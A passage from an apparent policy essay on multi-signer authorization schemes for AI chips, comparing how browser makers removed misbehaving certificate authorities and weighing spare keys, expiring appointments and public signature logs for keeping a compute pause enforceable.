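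| CNNIC, China | A customer made unauthorized certificates for Google's sites | 20 March 2015 | 1 April 2015 | 12 days |
| WoSign, China | Dozens of backdated certificates and a concealed takeover of another authority | August 2016 | 21 October 2016 | 2 months |
| Symantec, United States | 127 faulty certificates by its own count, at least 30,000 by Google's | 19 January 2017 | April 2018 for older certificates, October 2018 for all | 15 to 21 months |
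| Entrust, United States | About 26,000 certificates that broke a rule, which it was slow to revoke | March 2024 | 11 November 2024 | 8 months |
| Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan, and Netlock, Hungary | A year of poor conduct | No single date | 31 July 2025 | 2 months from the announcement |
| eMudhra, India | Eight guessable keys | 17 October 2026 | 17 October 2026 | Under 2 hours |

Urgency explains part of the difference. Criminals could have used eMudhra's keys that evening, and somebody was already using DigiNotar's false certificates to read Iranians' email. DigiNotar had noticed the intrusion on 19 July but didn't warn the public, which delayed the response by almost six weeks.

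Size seems to explain much of the rest. CNNIC and Symantec had both let outsiders issue certificates without proper control, but Symantec was far bigger, having issued more than 30% of the web's valid certificates in early 2015. Google first proposed rejecting Symantec's older certificates from August 2017. Google (2017) moved the date to April 2018 after what it calls significant debate, and Google (2018) offered companies a setting to postpone the change on their own computers. In mid-2018, about 3.5% of the million most popular sites still had certificates that would soon stop working, according to SecurityWeek.

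Mozilla then delayed its final step by one Firefox release. According to Mozilla, it also exempted some intermediate keys, including Apple's, under Symantec's roots. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, so customers had another supplier.

Some customers can delay a removal even in an emergency. Dutch government websites used DigiNotar's certificates, so the government asked Microsoft to delay the update removing DigiNotar, and Microsoft held it back in the Netherlands for a week.

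A signer in a 3-of-3 scheme would be harder to remove than Symantec was, because every chip would depend on it and its customers could not switch to a competitor. Judging by the record of certificate authorities on the web, people would tolerate a lot of misbehaviour before removing it.

### The list keepers as final authority

Chrome keeps a certificate authority on its list only if the authority's value to users exceeds the risk of keeping it, as Google (2025) explained when it dropped Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock. Google decides what counts as value and risk. Dickson (2024) wrote in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* that the decision to drop Entrust was firm, but that Entrust might earn back its place later.

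Google also makes rules for the whole industry. *Chrome's March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that from March 2027, Chrome will warn visitors to sites that rely on a particular class of authority keys. From September 2027, Chrome will accept no more than two active website roots from each authority, and DigiCert is already reorganizing its keys to comply.

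Google and Microsoft also run their own certificate authorities, so they judge both their competitors and themselves. When Microsoft's authority missed a five-day deadline for revoking certificates, a commenter in Mozilla Bugzilla's *Microsoft PKI Services* complained that Entrust's removal had started with a similar lapse. Microsoft's authority was not removed, though one missed deadline does not prove favouritism.

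All four list keepers are American. They have mostly given public reasons for removing authorities, and they have removed two large American ones as well as foreign ones. But governments have started to resist. Russia set up its own authority in 2022, after foreign ones stopped serving sanctioned sites, and the Russian browser Yandex accepts it. An EU law passed in 2024 requires browsers to recognize certificates from authorities that European governments approve. A browser maker that suspects a security breach can still block one, but it has to inform regulators, who can ask it to reverse the decision.

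Someone would have to keep an equivalent list for AI chips. If a chipmaker could add and remove signers with a firmware update, a government could end a pause by ordering the chipmaker to replace whoever was refusing to sign. China would also have no reason to trust a Chinese signer's key if an American company could cancel it.

### What changes when the key is in a chip

A browser can get a new list within hours, but other software takes longer, even on the same computer. Apple blocked eMudhra's keys in its Safari browser on 19 October but did not fix the command-line tools that come with its Macs until 9 November. Ivezic (2026), in *eMudhra CA Key Failure Is a Q-Day Rehearsal for Web PKI*, expects connected devices and some other systems to take years. A public key fixed in a chip's circuits can't be removed until the owner replaces the chip.

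People who use a browser want it to reject a thief's certificates, but a data centre's owner wants its chips to run. During a pause, the owner would gladly install a message that replaced a signer who was refusing to sign, and would try to block a message that cancelled a stolen key.

When all three signers must sign (3 of 3), the bigger problem is a signer that wrongly refuses. Removing it without naming a replacement doesn't help, because the chips would still need a third signature. If the requirement instead dropped to two signatures after a removal, two signers could remove the third and then keep the chips running by themselves.

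The power to remove a signer conflicts with the purpose of the scheme, because the signer that others most want to remove may be the only one enforcing a justified pause. If a procedure can replace a stubborn signer in ten weeks, a single signer can maintain a pause for only about ten weeks.

### Spare keys and successors

The simplest remedy is a spare key with Caliptra-style fuses, which would let a signer recover from the loss or theft of a key. It would not stop an institution that has become corrupt, which could sign with the spare too.

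Chips could be designed to cancel a stolen key when they receive a cancellation signed with that key. The signature would prove that the sender had the key, just as Wayne's signed message could only have come from someone who had eMudhra's keys. A thief who sent a cancellation would only make the stolen key useless. The domain name system already retires its root keys with a notice signed by the old key. Chip owners could still block the cancellation during a pause, so this method works best against thefts that the signer discovers before the pause.

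To remove an institution, a different one has to hold the spare. Suppose a fourth institution keeps a reserve key, and it can take over from a signer if the other two signers and the reserve all agree. In the three-signer example with invented numbers, each institution has a 50% chance of signing in a crisis when it should refuse. The pause then fails in either of two ways:

- all three signers sign, which has a chance of 0.5³ = 12.5%;
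- exactly one refuses and the reserve, which wants to sign, replaces it, which has a chance of 3 × 0.5³ × 0.5 = 18.75%.

The total is about 31%, much worse than the 12.5% under plain 3 of 3 but better than the 50% under 2 of 3. In return, a signer that lost its key or collapsed in a lawsuit would no longer stop the chips permanently.

The scheme could keep most of that benefit with fewer drawbacks by allowing a signer to be replaced only for misconduct, not for refusing to sign. A panel of judges would have to tell the two apart, and the chips could require the panel's signature as well before accepting a replacement. The slowness of judges would be partly an advantage, because if a case took longer than the pause, nobody could use an invented charge to end the pause early. But an honest mistake that stopped the chips would also last as long as the case, unless the accused signer agreed to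 step aside.

The reserve institution would need the same care as the others. It might guard a key for ten years without using it, and DigiNotar and eMudhra failed even at tasks they performed regularly. It could practice by signing harmless test messages in public ceremonies.

### Appointments that expire

A signer's appointment could also expire unless renewed. The chip would contain a permanent appointment key, which would sign a new list of signers every year, and the chip would reject signatures from anyone whose appointment had expired. This needs a clock that the owner cannot set back. The advantage is that owners could not keep a removed signer in place by blocking the new list, because a chip that never received it would stop working.

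Browser makers use expiry mainly to retire old keys. Mozilla stops accepting a root for websites once its key is more than 15 years old, according to Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*. Wilson's *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* lists roots due for removal and has a column for each one's replacement, where several entries read "None / migrate". A 3-of-3 chip scheme would have to replace every signer it removed, because it needs all three signatures.

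Annual appointments would move the final decision to whoever held the appointment key. If several governments held it and had to agree unanimously, they would have to choose, as the Security Council does, between mandates that expire unless renewed, which one veto can end, and mandates that continue until revoked, which one veto can protect. Requiring a majority or supermajority instead would make both problems less likely, and long, staggered terms would also help, as they do at a central bank.

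### What a log of signatures would show

Buterin's idea of requiring proof that a signature is on a blockchain serves the same purpose as the logs. Google (2026) plans to start introducing a new type of web certificate based on the same idea in early 2027, with help from the companies that run today's logs. Each certificate will itself prove that the authority has put it in a public log, so an authority will not be able to issue one secretly.

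| What a signer might do | Would the log expose it? |
|---|---|
| Secretly sign months ahead for a favoured customer | Yes, if chips require proof of publication |
| Sign two conflicting versions of the rules | Yes |
| Refuse to sign | Yes, but not the reason |
| License a smuggler's chip | Only if someone can connect the licence to the smuggler |
| Let a thief copy its key | Not until the thief uses it |
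| Create a guessable key | No, but outsiders could test the public key |
| Sign because of a threat or a bribe | No, the signature looks the same |

A log of 52 global signatures a year would be small enough for anyone to check by eye. Per-chip licences would be far harder to publish. Petrie's example needs two billion a day, about 200 times the number of certificates that Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, was issuing daily in late 2025. Competitors could also learn from the entries how many chips a company was running and when.

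Requiring proof of publication would make the log's operator another party that could stop the chips. *cas are issuing broken certificates again* describes certificates that would not work on Apple devices because they relied on logs that were not on Apple's list. A chip scheme would need several logs in different countries and should accept proof from any two of them. Separate monitors would also have to compare the copies of each log that different people receive, because a chip without an internet connection could not detect a false copy.

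A log helps least against coercion, but it would still make the result public. If a signer had refused for 20 weeks and then signed in the 21st without publishing a vote or a reason, everyone would see the change, and the other signers could ask to speak to its officers before deciding whether to sign.
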